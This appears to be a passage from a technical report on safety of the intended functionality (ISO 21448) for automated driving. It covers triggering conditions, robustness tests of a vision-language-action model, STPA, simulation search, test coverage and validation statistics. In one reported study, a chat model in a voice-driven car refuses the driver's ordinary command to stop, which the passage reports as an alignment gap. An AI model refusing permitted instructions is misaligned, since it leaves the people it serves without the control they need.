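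In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an openly available VLA model with 10 billion parameters, on 1,996 real driving clips. They ran each clip first clean and then with each of eight disturbances: random noise at four strengths ($\sigma$ = 10, 30, 50 and 70), a darker image, a brighter image, and two densities of fog. This gave 15,968 disturbed runs.

They examined two things for each type of scene, one of which was how much noise the model tolerates. They measured error as the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths, and called a noise level safe if the average error stayed within 15% of the error on clean images. Across all scenes, the highest safe noise level was $\sigma$ = 50.

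The other was how bad the failures are. In the 5,443 runs where the disturbance changed the model's explanation, they measured how far the path had moved from the one predicted on clean images. A statistical clustering method sorted the results into six bands, with mean deviations from 5.3 to 124 metres. Each deviation aggregates the gaps at 64 points along the path, so the car would not end up 124 metres off course. The two highest bands together contain about 5% of these runs.

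| Scene | Clips | Highest safe noise | In the two worst bands, of runs with a changed explanation | In the two worst bands, of all disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Right turn | 40 | 70 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% | 3.1% |

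The last column is calculated from the paper's counts and includes only runs in which the explanation changed. A seventh type of scene, nudging to the right, had the lowest limit ($\sigma$ = 30) but only seven clips.

The model tolerates the most noise at stop signals and intersections, but its failures there are also the most severe. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute this to the kind of decision involved. A traffic light has high contrast and remains visible through heavy noise, but if the model gets it wrong, the car goes when it should stop. Lane-keeping errors start at lower noise levels and stay small. The junction results are the closest in the study to the class discussed here, because going and stopping are both ordinary outputs at a junction.

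The noise limits are less certain than they look in the table. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj resampled the clips, stop signals reached the limit of 70 in only 56% of the samples, and intersections in 58%. The 15% allowance is also relative to the model's error on clean images, which is 2.47 metres at stop signals and 1.31 metres in lane keeping. The error can therefore grow by 37 centimetres at stop signals before exceeding the allowance, but by only 20 in lane keeping. This may explain part of the apparent robustness at stop signals. Failures at intersections are also not rare by every measure, since the explanation changed in 36% of disturbed runs there, compared with 26% in lane keeping.

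A larger limitation here is that all eight disturbances degrade the image without changing the situation it shows. To test for outputs that are ordinary but wrong in context, researchers would have to keep the image sharp and change a single fact, such as whether a bus has its stop arm out. The study does not do this, so its results apply more to glare and fog than to situations such as a stopped school bus.

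### Language models that choose or judge

Talk2Drive, an open-source research system, uses a simpler arrangement in which one program transcribes what the driver says and a general-purpose language model then selects a script for the car to run, such as "stop" or "lane change left". *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* tests Talk2Drive with four language models and 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorway, intersection and parking scenes.

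When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. Such refusals are among the most ordinary outputs of a chat model and are usually harmless in a chat window. In the car, however, the driver needed the model to return one of the scripts. The paper treats this as a problem of value alignment. It is also a gap in the specification, since someone has to decide what the car does when the model doesn't return a script.

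Other errors were harder to notice because the model returned a valid script. All four models responded to "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane. The driver may want that behind a slow lorry on a motorway, but it may also put the car in the path of an overtaking vehicle. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was empty, and the car received a command to move left. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" was transcribed as the single word "you". The model still returned a command to stop, which happened to be right, so a correct script doesn't prove that the driver's instruction was transcribed correctly.

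Agreement with a baseline that picks scripts by keyword ranged from 57% to 70%. The paper stresses that these figures don't measure accuracy, and the baseline itself picks a lane change for "Please speed up". Thirty commands are enough to show that such failures happen, but too few to estimate how often.

A command to stop can also be wrong for its context because it comes too late. The fastest model took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to command, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 51 metres. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took up to 105 seconds, during which the same car would travel almost three kilometres. All four models now have successors, so the delays will become outdated sooner than the errors of interpretation.

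*Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues, 2026) compared how three models judged 16 real seven-second scenes with pedestrians close to the car. For each scene, the models received the same structured description, including speed, detected objects and their distances. They had to rate the risk from 0 to 6 and name its main cause, but they did not drive.

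Carvalho and colleagues combined the differences in severity, alarms, evidence and causes into one score. By this score, the models' outputs largely agreed on five scenes, differed moderately on six and strongly on five. The model that could also process images gave higher ratings on average and more often reached level 4, which counted as high risk. After pedestrians, the main danger named most often was rear-end collisions for one model, sideways conflicts for another and dense traffic for the third.

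Carvalho and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the models' ratings to ambiguous scenes. Some of it arose because one model had pictures and the other two did not. The descriptions also contained only one snapshot per second, which could easily miss a pedestrian's glance or first step. Because no scene had an agreed right answer, the study doesn't show whether the cautious model was correct. Still, each rating was normal for the model that gave it. If a planner braked when the rating reached level 4, the choice of language model would determine whether the car slowed down for the same people.

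### Does sense-plan-act analysis survive?

ISO 21448's basic definitions refer to the scenario and the behaviour of the whole vehicle, so they do not depend on a separate planner. Priyadershi and Frtunikj can therefore treat the noise level at which a VLA model exceeds its error allowance as a triggering condition. They note, however, that automotive standards do not yet cover such models, and they call their analysis exploratory.

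The analysis of individual elements is harder to apply to an end-to-end model. Conrad and Schildbach could assign every insufficiency to the planner because they assumed its inputs were reliable, but an end-to-end model has no object list to make that assumption about. Its only output insufficiency is a bad path, and engineers cannot tell from the path alone whether the model failed to detect the bus, detected it but misjudged it, or learned that passing buses is acceptable. Even in modular systems, the boundaries were less clear than the scheme suggests, as Cruise's combined subsystem and Waymo's prediction software show. But those systems had named parts with separate jobs, so engineers had somewhere to look for the cause.

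The explanations that VLA models produce are a poor substitute for the missing object list, because an explanation that mentions the bus is only weak evidence that the bus influenced the path. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's data, the explanations carry some information, since the path moved about five times as far when the explanation changed as when it did not. However, the amount of change in the text had almost no relation to the amount of change in the path, and 71% of the changed explanations still named the same type of action.

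Engineers can recover part of the old analysis by experiment, using the model's behaviour to distinguish problems of sensing, planning and specification. Suppose a VLA model drives past a stopped school bus in simulation. If it stops once the stop arm is larger or better lit, the weakness is probably in sensing. If it brakes for the same stop arm on an empty road but not when a vehicle is waiting behind, it evidently detects the arm, and the weakness lies in how it weighs the arm against the vehicle behind. If it never stops for any bus, engineers should look at what it was trained to do. These inferences are less certain than those from a log of intermediate results, because changing one thing in an image can change others, but they point to different remedies.

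The last possibility matters for a model that learns from recorded driving, because the recordings serve as much of its specification. On the morning of 12 January in Austin, the Waymo and five other vehicles passed the stopped bus, and the NTSB describes the other five as passenger vehicles. A model trained to imitate drivers like these would also learn to pass, unless someone removed or corrected the examples. A test that scores the model by its distance from the recorded path would then count passing the bus as correct.

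## How do engineers look for triggering conditions?

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires developers to identify potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and to evaluate how they affect safety. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, clause 7.3.1 also calls for each condition to be traceable to the insufficiency it activates. If the system's response carries too much risk, developers improve the function or restrict its use under clause 8, then repeat the analysis.

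The standard doesn't require a particular method. Its guidance on scenario and system analysis is in an annex marked "informative", meaning that it isn't binding. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) states that no mature method yet exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

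The simplest approach is to work through a list. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, did this for the emergency brake of SPIDER, a test robot with four lidars that drives towards a stationary object. They began with clear weather and dry asphalt, then added conditions from a database one at a time. An excerpt from their analysis has three entries:

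| Potential triggering condition | Weakness | Hazard | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | The lidars may not see far enough | Collision | Add radar |
| Heavy fog | The lidars may report fog as an object | Needless braking | Improve detection, add other sensors |
| Heavy rain | The robot needs longer to stop on a wet road | Collision | Detect rain and brake earlier |

The entry for rain shows how a finding under clause 7 becomes a change under clause 8. The robot starts braking when the object is closer than

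$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\rho$ its response time, $a$ its maximum acceleration and $b$ the braking it can rely on. At 50 km/h, with $\rho$ = 1 s, $a$ = 2 m/s² and $b$ = 5 m/s², the distance is 40 metres. If a wet road halves the available braking, the robot needs 65 metres, and a system that still assumes dry asphalt will start braking 25 metres too late. The proposed remedy is to lower $b$ in the formula when it rains.

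Adding one condition at a time makes the cause of a hazard easier to identify, but it can miss errors that depend on a combination, such as a stop sign printed on an advertising board.

### Asking when a command would be dangerous

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for inadequate control as well as broken parts. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them.
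2. Draw the system as a control structure, with its controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask in which context it would be dangerous. A command in such a context is an unsafe control action.
4. Look for the causes of each unsafe control action.

The third step suits outputs that are ordinary but wrong for their context, because engineers start from a normal command and look for situations where it would do harm.

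In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a study for the US government, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) combined STPA with a review of known sensor and algorithm limits. They analyzed a generic Level 3 highway chauffeur, which drives the car on the highway, and identified four hazards: leaving the lane or road, changing into an occupied space, stopping a lane change halfway, and interfering with a more important safety system. They then listed 59 potential triggering events (the older term for triggering conditions) from system limits and 22 from foreseeable misuse, along with 126 example countermeasures. The study included no simulation or road tests, so these events are only candidates, like many of the conditions in Conrad and Schildbach's planner analysis.

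One of the 59 events shows how an ordinary output can be wrong for its context. When lane markings are missing, lane-centring systems commonly follow the vehicle ahead, so if that vehicle is swerving, the system may swerve too. To guard against this, the system could compare the leading vehicle's path with nearby landmarks before following it.

Becker and colleagues found this event using the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a US database of fatal crashes. They used its categories and other sources to compile 210 scenario variables as brainstorming prompts. The database already had a category for erratic driving, so the analysts had a description of the context before they began. Its crosswind category also led them to conditions that a camera cannot detect, such as wind and black ice. For these, they suggested monitoring the difference between the car's planned and actual paths.

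In *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues point out that STPA can use information about operating conditions but has no systematic way to specify them. They therefore add a step before the analysis. They draw a graph that connects elements of the scene, such as a bus-stop sign, to inferred facts, such as "this bus stop is valid", and then to the manoeuvre the vehicle should perform. Next, they apply keywords such as "not provided" or "too early" to each part of the graph and ask what could go wrong.

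They tried this on an automated people mover approaching a bus stop in Braunschweig, Germany. Applying "provided incorrectly" to the manoeuvre "keep lane and stop" produced a scenario in which the vehicle leaves its lane and drives onto the pavement. One possible cause is degraded sensing, such as when snow hides the kerb. Applying "not provided" to "valid bus stop" produced a scenario in which the vehicle stops where there is no valid stop and surprises the driver behind. Stopping for passengers is routine for a people mover, and in this scenario it is wrong only because of where the vehicle stops.

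The analysts found the second hazard by applying the keyword to the box for the stop's validity. If the graph had gone straight from "sign" to "stop", they would have had nothing to apply it to. The same would happen with a school bus if the graph treated it as another large vehicle. Ahlbrecht and colleagues also require every causal scenario to include at least one triggering condition and one functional insufficiency, which provides the traceability that clause 7 calls for. Their example covers a single bus stop, and they do not claim to have shown that the method scales.

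### Combining the elements of a scene

An ontology of things and their relationships lets software or an analyst work through combinations more thoroughly than a group can by brainstorming. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) built one ontology for things around the vehicle and another for the stages of perception, from receiving a signal to classifying an object. For each property of a thing, such as the material of a carton, they assumed the worst plausible value and worked out which stage it would affect. For example, a carton that barely reflects laser light weakens the signal returning to a lidar.

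The researchers applied the method to their own Level 3 road sweeper, which had one camera and two lidars. They identified 87 potential triggering conditions from seven sources of trouble, including pedestrians, leaves and rain. They tested 20 of these conditions on a campus road, and 15 caused unexpected behaviour.

| Result | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collision, with the safety driver intervening | 2 | Water droplets on the lidar |
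| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 | Person squatting or on a skateboard, leaves on the camera |
| Hesitant braking for a pedestrian | 5 | Person sitting by the road, umbrella hiding the head |
| Unintended behaviour without a hazard | 2 | Billboard with a picture of a person, pile of rubbish |

Most of the 20 conditions involved degraded sensing or unusual or partly hidden people and objects. The billboard is the clearest example of something that looks familiar but has a different meaning. It posed no hazard on the campus road, but the sweeper is meant to respond to a pedestrian by sounding a warning, stopping and waiting for the person to leave. A faster vehicle that stopped for the same picture could cause a rear-end collision.

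Some of the unusual pedestrians also led to ordinary outputs that were wrong for the context. When the camera failed to recognise a squatting person, the lidar still detected a stationary obstacle, and the sweeper drove around it. Driving around a box is correct, but a person may get up and step into the sweeper's path.

The method produced the billboard because Xing and colleagues had included resemblance among the relationships in their ontology. The other relationships cover things that hide one another, things that carry lights or objects, and weather or light that changes a surface. The carrying relationship might lead an analyst to a lorry loaded with traffic lights. None of the relationships concerns which lane a sign applies to, so no combination the software tried would produce the motorway-exit sign. The ontology also covers only perception, while Wan's thesis proposes a broader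 one that includes hazardous manoeuvres.

### Scenes that the experts' model does not explain

A third method starts from recorded errors and looks for those experts cannot yet explain. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a lidar system that sometimes missed objects, studied at the car-parts supplier Bosch.

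Experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which factors affect the probability of others. In this network, the chance of missing an object depended on whether something hid it, whether it was only partly in view, and whether there were reflections. Weather and light affected that chance through reflections. The researchers then estimated the probabilities from 80% of the data and looked for surprises in the rest.

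They measured surprise with a p-value. If the lidar misses a car in plain view, for example, the network assigns that outcome a low probability. The p-value is roughly the share of objects in the first set of data whose outcomes were at least as improbable. The software flagged a scene for the experts if more than 5% of its objects had p-values below 0.05, so one such object was enough in a scene with ten.

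On average, the software flagged fewer than 4% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. In the run on missed objects that flagged the most scenes, the experts saw no new triggering condition in 29 scenes and at least one candidate in 33. They then added the candidates they had labels for to the network and checked whether the expanded network left fewer scenes unexplained.

| Candidate | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
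|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −25% | Accepted |
| Motorway or urban road | −4% | Inconclusive, with very few urban data |
| Whether the vehicle was parked, stopped or moving | +29% | Rejected |

The experts also noticed cars loaded on a trailer in five scenes, a case similar to the lorry carrying traffic lights. Adee and colleagues could not test this candidate because their data had no label for it. The software had narrowed down where to look, but people recognised what was unusual about the scene. Someone would still have to label more examples before the network could use it.

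The method can miss errors of context in two ways. It relies on labels to identify misses and false detections, so if a printed stop sign is labelled as a real one, detecting it as real matches the label and is not flagged as surprising. The method also assumes that the first set of data does not contain the rare scenes. If the same error is common there, the network learns it as normal. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that even an accepted candidate may not be the real cause, because a third factor could explain both dense traffic and missed objects.

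### Searching in simulation

Engineers can use software to create scenarios in a simulator instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Random sampling covers a wide range of scenarios but finds rare failures only by chance. Evolutionary algorithms alter earlier scenarios at random and keep the more difficult ones, while reinforcement learning trains a program to provoke failures.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use two language models that run on a laptop. The search repeats these steps:

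1. The first model receives a description of the surroundings, the system and its requirements, and proposes scenarios.
2. The second model criticises them, and the first revises them.
3. The simulator runs each scenario 50 times.
4. If the system often fails, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it tries something different from the recent ones.

The system under test was a simulated robot, not a car. It had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander generated 512 scenarios with language models and 512 with each of two random methods. The language models' scenarios caused more collisions and fewer successful runs, but they covered less of the space of possible layouts. Two of the hardest scenarios packed obstacles around the robot's starting point, and in one of them the robot collided 144 times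 over 50 runs.

The comparison gives the language models an advantage, though. They usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random methods used either one to ten obstacles or five to ten. A random generator that always used ten obstacles and 20 tiles would be a fairer baseline and might close much of the gap.

Hodge and colleagues count a scenario $\theta$ as a triggering condition if the robot violates a safety constraint at any time during the run:

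$$TC(\theta) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad g(t) < 0 \ \text{ for some } t \in [0, T]$$

Here $g$ measures how well the robot is meeting the constraint, for example its distance from the nearest obstacle minus the required minimum.

This kind of search can find ordinary outputs that are wrong for their context. Driving onto a tile is normally the right thing for the robot to do, and is wrong only if another tile comes first. The simulator recorded these mistakes because the researchers had programmed the correct order. A driving simulator that checked only for collisions would record a success when a car passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Even if the language models proposed thousands of scenes with school buses, the search would miss this mistake until someone added the rule about stop arms.

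### Measuring what a condition does

A failed run does not show which part of the scenario caused the failure. Hodge and colleagues look for common themes in the language model's descriptions of the hardest scenarios, such as a dense cluster of obstacles near the start. Each description gives the intended design of the scenario, but the robot may have failed for another reason. The researchers could test whether the cluster's position was the cause by moving it away from the start and leaving everything else unchanged.

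Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, presents a way to do this with numbers. The engineer first chooses a suspected condition and a measure of danger, then draws a graph of how one could affect the other. The average causal effect is

$$ACE = E\big(\varphi \mid do(X = tc)\big) - E\big(\varphi \mid do(X = \neg tc)\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the measure of danger, $tc$ means that the condition is present and $\neg tc$ that it is absent. The term $do$ means that someone sets the condition instead of merely observing it. This matters because recorded drives in the dark may also have less traffic, so a plain comparison with daytime drives would mix the two effects. A simulator can set the condition directly. With recorded data, the graph shows which other factors the engineer has to adjust for.

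Neurohr, who works at DLR, describes 900 simulated runs in which a car with a camera met a cyclist who ignored its right of way. The measure of danger was how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision.

| Comparison | Extra braking needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| View blocked by parked cars or clear | 2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Low or high light | 0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| Heavy or light rain | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

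Together, the difference and the ratio for parked cars imply that the average braking needed rose from about 2.5 to 4.5 m/s². This large effect is a good reason to treat a blocked view as a confirmed triggering condition in this setting. Rain had no effect because the simulator did not model its influence. An engineer who did not know this could wrongly rule out rain as a triggering condition.

The same calculation would work for a condition that changes the meaning of a scene, such as whether a school bus has its stop arm out, but it would need a different measure of danger. If no child is crossing, a car that passes the bus may not need to brake to avoid a collision, so required braking would not reveal the violation.

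### Can software find the cause by itself?

Neurohr's method measures the effect of a suspected condition, but after an incident, engineers know the effect and need to find the cause. In the NVIDIA study, Priyadershi and colleagues tested how well software can help find it, using the 1,996 driving clips they had disturbed in seven ways.

The researchers first derived 19 criteria for evidence from ISO 21448 and three other safety documents. Of the six types of explanation method they scored, only structural causal models failed none of the criteria. But the researchers did the scoring themselves, and the criteria concern only the type of output, so a model whose causal links were all wrong would receive the same score.

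The fitted model linked brightness, darkness and random noise to the planned path, and these links appeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis on a different division of the clips. The model included no links for fog, motion blur, rain or partial blocking of the sensor. When the researchers relaxed the threshold for statistical significance from 0.01 to 0.05, a link for fog appeared as well, but those for motion blur, rain and partial blocking were still missing at 0.10.

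Priyadershi and colleagues attribute these three gaps to the statistical test, not to a lack of effect. The effects were smaller, and each of these disturbances was absent from at least 92% of the rows of data, which made its influence harder to detect. A different test might detect these effects, so a missing arrow is poor evidence that a condition is harmless.

Diagnosis was less successful. The researchers trained software to identify the disturbance from signals later in the chain, such as the shape of the path. It was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% that always guessing the most common answer would have achieved. In one clip, extra brightness at a stop signal moved the planned path by 32 metres, but the causal model's learned diagnosis was a symptom further down the chain.

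SHAP, the ranking method they criticise, was of some use when they applied it to silent failures, in which the path changed but the driving model's written explanation did not. It ranked the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the cases they examined. This could help an engineer decide what to examine first, but it would not establish the cause.

This task was easier than most real investigations because the researchers had added every disturbance themselves, so the correct answer was always on a short list. All seven disturbances degraded the image without changing the situation. A school bus's stop arm does change the situation, but the data would include a column for it only if someone had thought to record it, and software that chooses among recorded causes cannot select a missing one. Comparison with clean clips was the most reliable method in the study and revealed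 all seven effects. It would work for a stop arm as well as for fog, but an engineer would first have to suspect the stop arm and know what the car should do when it is out.

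## Why does good test coverage not show that the problem is absent?

Test coverage is the share of a list that a set of tests has reached, so the value of a high figure depends on the quality of the list. Engineers measure coverage against three different lists, and a stop sign printed on an advertisement can be missing from all of them.

| Coverage of | What it counts | How it can be complete without a printed stop sign |
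|---|---|---|
| ODD parameters | Values of each road, weather and traffic condition that at least one test includes | Some tests include stop signs and others include advertising boards |
| Scenarios | Types of situation, or specific versions of them, that the tests have run | The car approaches real stop signs at every permitted speed and in all permitted weather |
| The model's internals | Parts of the network that at least one test has activated | Real signs activate every part that a printed one would |

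*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) shows how a commercial test tool can turn a triggering condition into ODD parameters. Heavy snow becomes a visibility of at most 500 metres, light between 1 and 2,000 lux, and road friction multiplied by 0.8. For heavy snow at night, the tool adds the night-time limit of less than 1 lux and applies the stricter light limit. A printed stop sign is harder to express. The tool describes a scene in six layers, with traffic signs in one layer and advertising boards in another. A test with a sign beside a board covers both entries, even if no sign is printed on the board.

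Scenario coverage is closer to what a car has to do. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026), a paper by engineers at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, combines ODD parameters with 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes or stopping at a stop sign. Each test has a behaviour, conditions and pass criteria, for example a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. The list of behaviours, which is described as illustrative, includes responding to emergency vehicles but has no separate entry for a stopped school bus. A developer could test all 21 behaviours without including a stopped school bus in any test.

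It is also unclear how much scenario coverage is enough. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, found several ways to measure how completely a set of scenarios covers an ODD or a body of driving data, but no published threshold for sufficient coverage.

For conventional software, engineers often measure the share of code that their tests execute. This measure is nearly useless for a trained network, which performs much the same arithmetic for every image, so one picture can execute almost all of the code. Neuron coverage instead measures the share of the network's units that at least one test activates above a chosen level. But the network's output depends on which units are active together. A thousand units that are each on or off can form about $10^{301}$ patterns, and neuron coverage counts only the thousand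 individual units. A detector that treats real and printed signs alike will activate much the same units for both, so adding a printed sign to tests of real ones barely changes the score.

### Combinations

If 20 attributes describe a scene and each has five possible values, there are $5^{20}$ combinations, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. A simulator that completed a million tests a second would need three years to run them all.

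A common compromise is to test every pair of values. There are 4,750 such pairs and each test contains 190 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. But there are 142,500 combinations of three values and each test contains 1,140 of them, so fifty tests can cover at most 40%.

A small example shows how a trigger can escape. Suppose a planner wrongly passes a school bus with its stop arm out, but only if another vehicle is waiting behind the car and there is a free lane for going around the bus. These four tests include every pair of values:

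| Stop arm | Vehicle waiting behind | Free lane | What the car does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | No | No | Waits | Yes |
| In | Yes | Yes | Passes | Yes |
| Out | No | Yes | Waits | Yes |
| Out | Yes | No | Waits | Yes |

The planner passes all four tests. It fails only when the stop arm is out, a vehicle is waiting and the lane is free, and none of the tests includes that combination. Three attributes with two values each give eight combinations, so engineers could easily test them all and find the problem. With 20 attributes, they have to choose which combinations to test in depth, and they can choose only among listed attributes. If nobody has listed the stop arm, even all $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ combinations may not include it in a controlled way.

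Testing five speeds from a continuous range assumes that the car behaves similarly at the speeds in between. Betschinske and colleagues report that such smoothness does not hold in general. Finer steps reduce this problem, but going from five values to ten for each of 20 attributes multiplies the number of combinations by about a million. Shinde and colleagues cite Amersbach and Winner, who found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios statistically required for highly automated vehicles and the number that computers can run.

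### The test oracle

A test oracle is whatever determines whether an output counts as right or wrong. If the oracle is wrong, a test can include the scene that triggers the problem and still fail to detect it.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 labelled stop signs, but ten of them are pictures on advertisements that have the same label as real signs. One detector reports all 10,000 and scores 100%. A second reports the 9,990 real signs, ignores the ten pictures and scores 99.9%. A developer who chooses the higher score chooses the detector that would make a car stop for advertisements. A test set a hundred times larger, labelled the same way, would lead to the same choice with more statistical confidence.

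Tests of a whole vehicle often use measures of danger instead of labels. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues describe a tool whose measures include violations of a minimum safe distance and the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course. Engineers compare results with and without a suspected triggering condition, as in Neurohr's simulated runs. This should work well for snow, which makes a car stop later or limits what its sensors detect.

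A measure based on distance or time to collision would work less well for a stopped school bus. In the first event that Waymo linked to its 2025 recall, the car slowed to 5 mph for the bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. Hard braking at that speed stops a car in about 30 centimetres, so such a measure could easily rate this as careful driving. Shinde and colleagues treat legal compliance as separate from safety, so a car can fail a test without coming close to anyone.

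Once its cars were on the road, Waymo had a more suitable measure, the rate at which they passed school buses with the stop arm extended. Its engineers found the behaviour, which a count of crashes would not have revealed, while analysing an increase in that rate.

Human behaviour can serve as a test oracle in situations that no written rule covers, but it can also lead a test to accept the behaviour it is supposed to detect. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. A test that required a car to be no worse than surrounding traffic might have accepted the Waymo's behaviour in the January 2026 incident in Austin, where other drivers ignored the same bus.

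### Rare conditions

By the arithmetic of ISO's stopping rule, a million-kilometre test has a probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, of completely missing a condition that a car meets once per million kilometres on average. The same rule, turned around, gives a limit on the rate after a clean test. With no events in $n$ kilometres, the 95% upper bound is

$$\lambda \le \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

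That bound assumes that the oracle detects every event. If it detects only a share $q$, the bound becomes $3/(qn)$. An oracle that detects one event in ten requires ten times the distance to reach the same bound, and one that detects none cannot establish a bound at any distance.

How much testing and repair can reduce the risk also depends on whether the hazardous behaviour comes from a few common conditions or many rare ones. Suppose the car behaves dangerously once per 100,000 kilometres, always because of the same trigger. A million-kilometre test will include about ten events, and one repair could solve the problem. Now suppose the same rate comes from 1,000 different triggers, each encountered once per 100 million kilometres. The test will again include about ten events, but probably with ten different causes. If the developers repair all ten, 990 triggers remain and the rate has fallen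 by only 1%.

The rule also assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. Betschinske and colleagues add that the test has to cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently, for example through a suitable choice of routes. A fleet that drove only during the school holidays could cover a great distance without meeting a bus loading pupils. Conversely, a test car that passes the same misleading advertisement every day may produce many events with one cause.

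### From an acceptance criterion to a distance

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 keeps the logic of the 2019 calculation for needless emergency braking. It still starts from the average distance between human-caused rear-end collisions, $B$, a safety factor, $y$, and the probability, $P$, that needless braking causes such a collision. According to Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the supplier Continental funded, the newer text splits that probability into three parts:

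$$P = P(E \mid HB)\, P(C \mid E)\, P(S \mid C)$$

$HB$ is the hazardous behaviour, here needless braking. $E$ means that someone is exposed to it, such as a driver following closely, $C$ that nobody can control the situation, and $S$ that the result is severe enough to count. If a vehicle is close behind in 40% of cases, its driver cannot avoid a collision in 25% of those, and every collision counts, $P$ is 0.1. For a confidence level $\alpha$, the validation target is then

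$$\tau = -\ln(1-\alpha)\, y\, B\, P$$

With $B$ = 10 million kilometres and $y$ = 2, the acceptance criterion is no more than one collision per 20 million kilometres. To show this with 95% confidence, developers need about six million kilometres of driving without needless braking. If they treated every needless braking event as a collision, they would need 60 million kilometres.

Raising the confidence level from 63% to 99% also multiplies the test distance by 4.6. (Betschinske and colleagues give the lower figure as 67%, but a factor of 4.6 corresponds to 63%.) A system must also be better to pass at a higher confidence level. To have a 90% chance of completing the test at 95% confidence without an event, a car's rate of needless braking must be about 1/28 of the limit.

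If a needless braking event occurs near the end of the test, the developers cannot simply keep driving until the average looks good again. A test that allows one event from the start must cover 4.74 times the average distance between events at the limit, compared with 3.00 times for a test that allows none. If developers plan the shorter test and extend it to 4.74 only after seeing one event, the chance of passing a system exactly at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The calculation also needs an oracle, someone who decides whether each braking event was needless.

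### Shortening the drive

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance but quantified few of the savings, so several figures in this table come from applying their formulas or from the braking example.

| Method | Main assumption | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Count hazardous behaviour instead of harm | The probability of harm is known | Tenfold in the braking example |
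| Separate the trigger from the response | Both estimates apply to the system under test | Large if the trigger is much more common than the failure |
| Test redundant channels separately | The channels have no shared weakness, or engineers can model it | Large if failures are nearly independent |
| Lower the confidence level | Someone can justify the greater uncertainty | Two-thirds when going from 95% to 63% |
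| Evaluate results as they arrive (sequential testing) | The test's limits are at least as strict as the acceptance criterion | Mainly avoids restarts after an event |
| Use Bayesian statistics | The prior belief about the rate is justified | 36% at 95% confidence with one common prior |
| Choose difficult routes | Engineers can correct for the unusual mix of conditions | Not quantified for road tests |
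| Extrapolate from near misses | Near misses and failures follow the same pattern | Substantial in studies of collision rates |
| Reuse recorded drives | The recordings represent what the new system would receive | A new drive may be unnecessary if only software changes |
| Test selected scenarios | They cover at least as much as the drive would | Not yet proven in practice |

Testing two redundant channels separately is much quicker than testing them as a pair, but it can underestimate how often both are wrong at once. Suppose each channel reports a false obstacle in one scene in 1,000, and the car brakes only when both do. If their errors were independent, both would report a false obstacle in one scene in a million. But if one scene in 100,000 misleads both channels for the same reason, the combined rate is about 11 times higher. A misleading context can easily cause such shared errors.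 For example, two cameras may both mistake the same printed sign for a real one.

Near misses may also be less informative for this class of problem. Extreme value analysis, the statistical method in that row, uses the most critical moments in ordinary driving to estimate how often something worse will happen. In studies by Åsljung and others that Betschinske and colleagues cite, it produced collision estimates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than the usual test, but the results depended heavily on the measure of danger. Following distance shrinks gradually before a collision, so close calls help predict collisions. A detector that confidently accepts traffic signs printed on advertisements as real may give no such warning while the car passes advertisements without them.

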